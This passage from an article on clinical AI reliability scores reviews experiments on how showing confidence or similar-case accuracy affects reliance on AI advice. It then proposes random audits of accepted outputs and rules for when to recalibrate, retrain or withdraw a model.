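In many clinics, a person sees the score and decides how to act on it. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article in a medical journal, recommends showing physicians how well an AI system performed on similar past cases. It draws on an experiment with 272 participants, in which giving the system's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions but giving its overall accuracy did not.

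Those participants were US adults recruited online, not physicians. They guessed whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, according to *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), the report of the original experiment. Each participant did ten practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned after every guess whether it was right. Four of the five groups had help from an AI that was right on 80% of the cases.

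The figure for similar cases came from a simple learned calibrator. The researchers trained a decision tree on which cases the AI had got right, used it to sort people into groups, and showed the AI's accuracy within each group. (They trained the tree on the AI's own training data, where the AI was right 90% of the time, which risks overstating its accuracy on new cases.)

| What participants saw | Average score |
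|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. The one-point difference between them is smaller than its standard error, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer accuracy on similar cases to an ordinary confidence score.

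Showing participants the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases made them more likely to follow its wrong answers when those figures were too high. The AI was wrong on eight scored cases, and the researchers had chosen four of these so that both figures were too high. On those four, showing confidence multiplied the odds that participants would follow the wrong answer by 2.8, compared with showing the answer alone, and showing accuracy on similar cases multiplied them by 1.9. On the other four, where both figures were suitably low, showing confidence reduced the odds by 39% and showing accuracy reduced them by 45%.

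When the AI was wrong but confident, its accuracy on similar cases may have misled people less than its confidence score did, but the difference in the original data was not statistically significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* goes further than these data support when it describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable in that situation.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a similar pattern among 184 members of the public who solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI was confident in its right answers and unsure of its wrong ones, but by only 2 points when it was unsure of its right answers and confident in its wrong ones. The researchers call the first condition "calibrated", but it also gave the AI perfect discrimination between right and wrong answers, which no clinical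 calibrator comes close to.

Studies with medical staff are smaller, and several found that a reliability score does not stop people from accepting errors. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model that showed its uncertainty. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, found that people agreed less with the AI and took longer when its confidence was low. When its confidence was high, their performance fell slightly, which suggests they checked less.

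Experience affects how people respond to wrong advice. In a breast imaging simulation with 20 residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of following a wrong AI estimate were about 90% lower for advanced residents than for those early in their training. But experts can also ignore good advice. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* followed the AI's correct advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where it could have helped them.

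*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports a test in which nine physicians assessed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans. Showing the AI's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut the average review from 45 to 39 seconds. Higher trust is not evidence of better decisions, and faster review is a benefit only if physicians still catch the errors.

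A clinic can also hide outputs that are likely to be wrong. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, this brought treatment accuracy back up to only 55%, less than halfway to the level clinicians reached without AI. Clinicians failed to treat 31% of conditions that needed treatment when they worked alone, and 42% when told that the AI was deferring to them. The increase was 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong, whereas a real calibrator would hide many more correct ones.

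If deferral makes clinicians miss more disease, it also raises $e$ in the acceptance rule.

### Errors that nobody records

When a clinic accepts an output without review, it usually doesn't learn whether the output was right. Suppose it accepts 700 of 1,000 outputs a month and reviews the other 300. If errors among the accepted outputs rise from 7 to 70, its review records look the same. Some of the affected patients will seek care again with worse symptoms, but often months later and perhaps at another hospital.

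Retraining the calibrator on these records doesn't solve the problem, because the clinic has labels only for low-scoring outputs. The new calibrator's estimates of how often high-scoring outputs are right would be extrapolated from those labels. The clinic would then have the least evidence for the scores it uses to decide which outputs to leave unreviewed.

Even if a clinician signs every report, the signatures may not be useful labels. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. If radiologists behave the same way, they will look least carefully at the outputs with the highest reliability scores, and their agreement will make those outputs appear more accurate than they are.

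The remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted outputs. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a study of physicians' responses to AI advice, also suggests audits as one way to keep their confidence in line with a model's reliability. An audit could work as follows:

1. When the system accepts an output, it selects the case for audit with a fixed, recorded probability.
2. A clinician who can't see the output or its score reads the case from the beginning.
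3. A second expert, a later test or the patient's follow-up settles disagreements. Some cases where the reader and the model agree need the same check, because both can miss the same disease.
4. The clinic estimates the error rate among all accepted outputs, again weighting each labelled case by one divided by its chance of selection.

The weighting lets the clinic sample small groups more heavily. If 5% of accepted outputs concern children, a random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 such outputs. The clinic should also estimate the error rates for positive and negative reports separately, because the two kinds of error have different consequences.

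As with a vendor's update, a few hundred labels can reveal a large rise in the error rate but may miss a small one. If the clinic audits 300 outputs chosen with equal probability and raises an alarm at seven or more errors, it will detect a rise from 1% to 5% almost every time, but a rise from 1% to 2% only about 40% of the time.

With the costs used earlier, 300 audit reviews cost 600. If the accuracy of accepted outputs fell to 90%, accepting an output would cost 8 more on average than reviewing it, so the extra cost of accepting 75 outputs would equal the cost of the whole audit.

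### When to recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes that hospitals and vendors agree in advance on what counts as a failure and what happens next. The vendor supplies figures on accuracy, calibration, subgroup performance and uncertainty, and the hospital verifies them every year and whenever the model or the patient population changes. If the figures differ materially from those at deployment, the responses range from recalibrating the model to suspending it.

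A yearly check is too slow on its own, because a clinic that accepts 700 outputs a month could accept 8,400 before it noticed a fault. Kelly also suggests treating a statistically significant rise in calibration error as a possible trigger for action. That test would miss serious faults in small samples and flag trivial ones in very large samples. The clinic could instead act when the audit suggests that the expected harm from accepting outputs now outweighs the burden of reviewing them.

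The right response depends on what has gone wrong:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Scores too high or too low, but ranking still good | Recalibrate on new labels, and review more outputs until then |
| Scores no longer separate right outputs from wrong ones | Retrain the calibrator, and review every output until then |
| Fault limited to one group of patients | Stop accepting outputs for that group, and collect labels from it |
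| Vendor has changed the primary model | Stop accepting outputs until new labels show that the scores still hold |
| No threshold makes acceptance cheaper than review | Withdraw automatic acceptance |

The clinic needs labels for outputs with both high and low scores to tell the first two faults apart, so it should combine the audit with its ordinary reviews. If the primary model has become too inaccurate to help clinicians, the hospital should withdraw the model as well, because a new calibrator cannot correct its answers.

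Regulators place most duties on the manufacturer. In March 2026, Kelly compared the proposed agreement with EU and US rules. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to manage risks continuously, declare accuracy levels, monitor performance after sale and give users the information they need to interpret outputs. On the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to a year. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers get updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan should set out the tests and acceptance criteria for each change, and it can include triggers such as data drift. Manufacturers should not release updates that fail the criteria. None of the provisions Kelly lists requires a probability that each output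 is correct.
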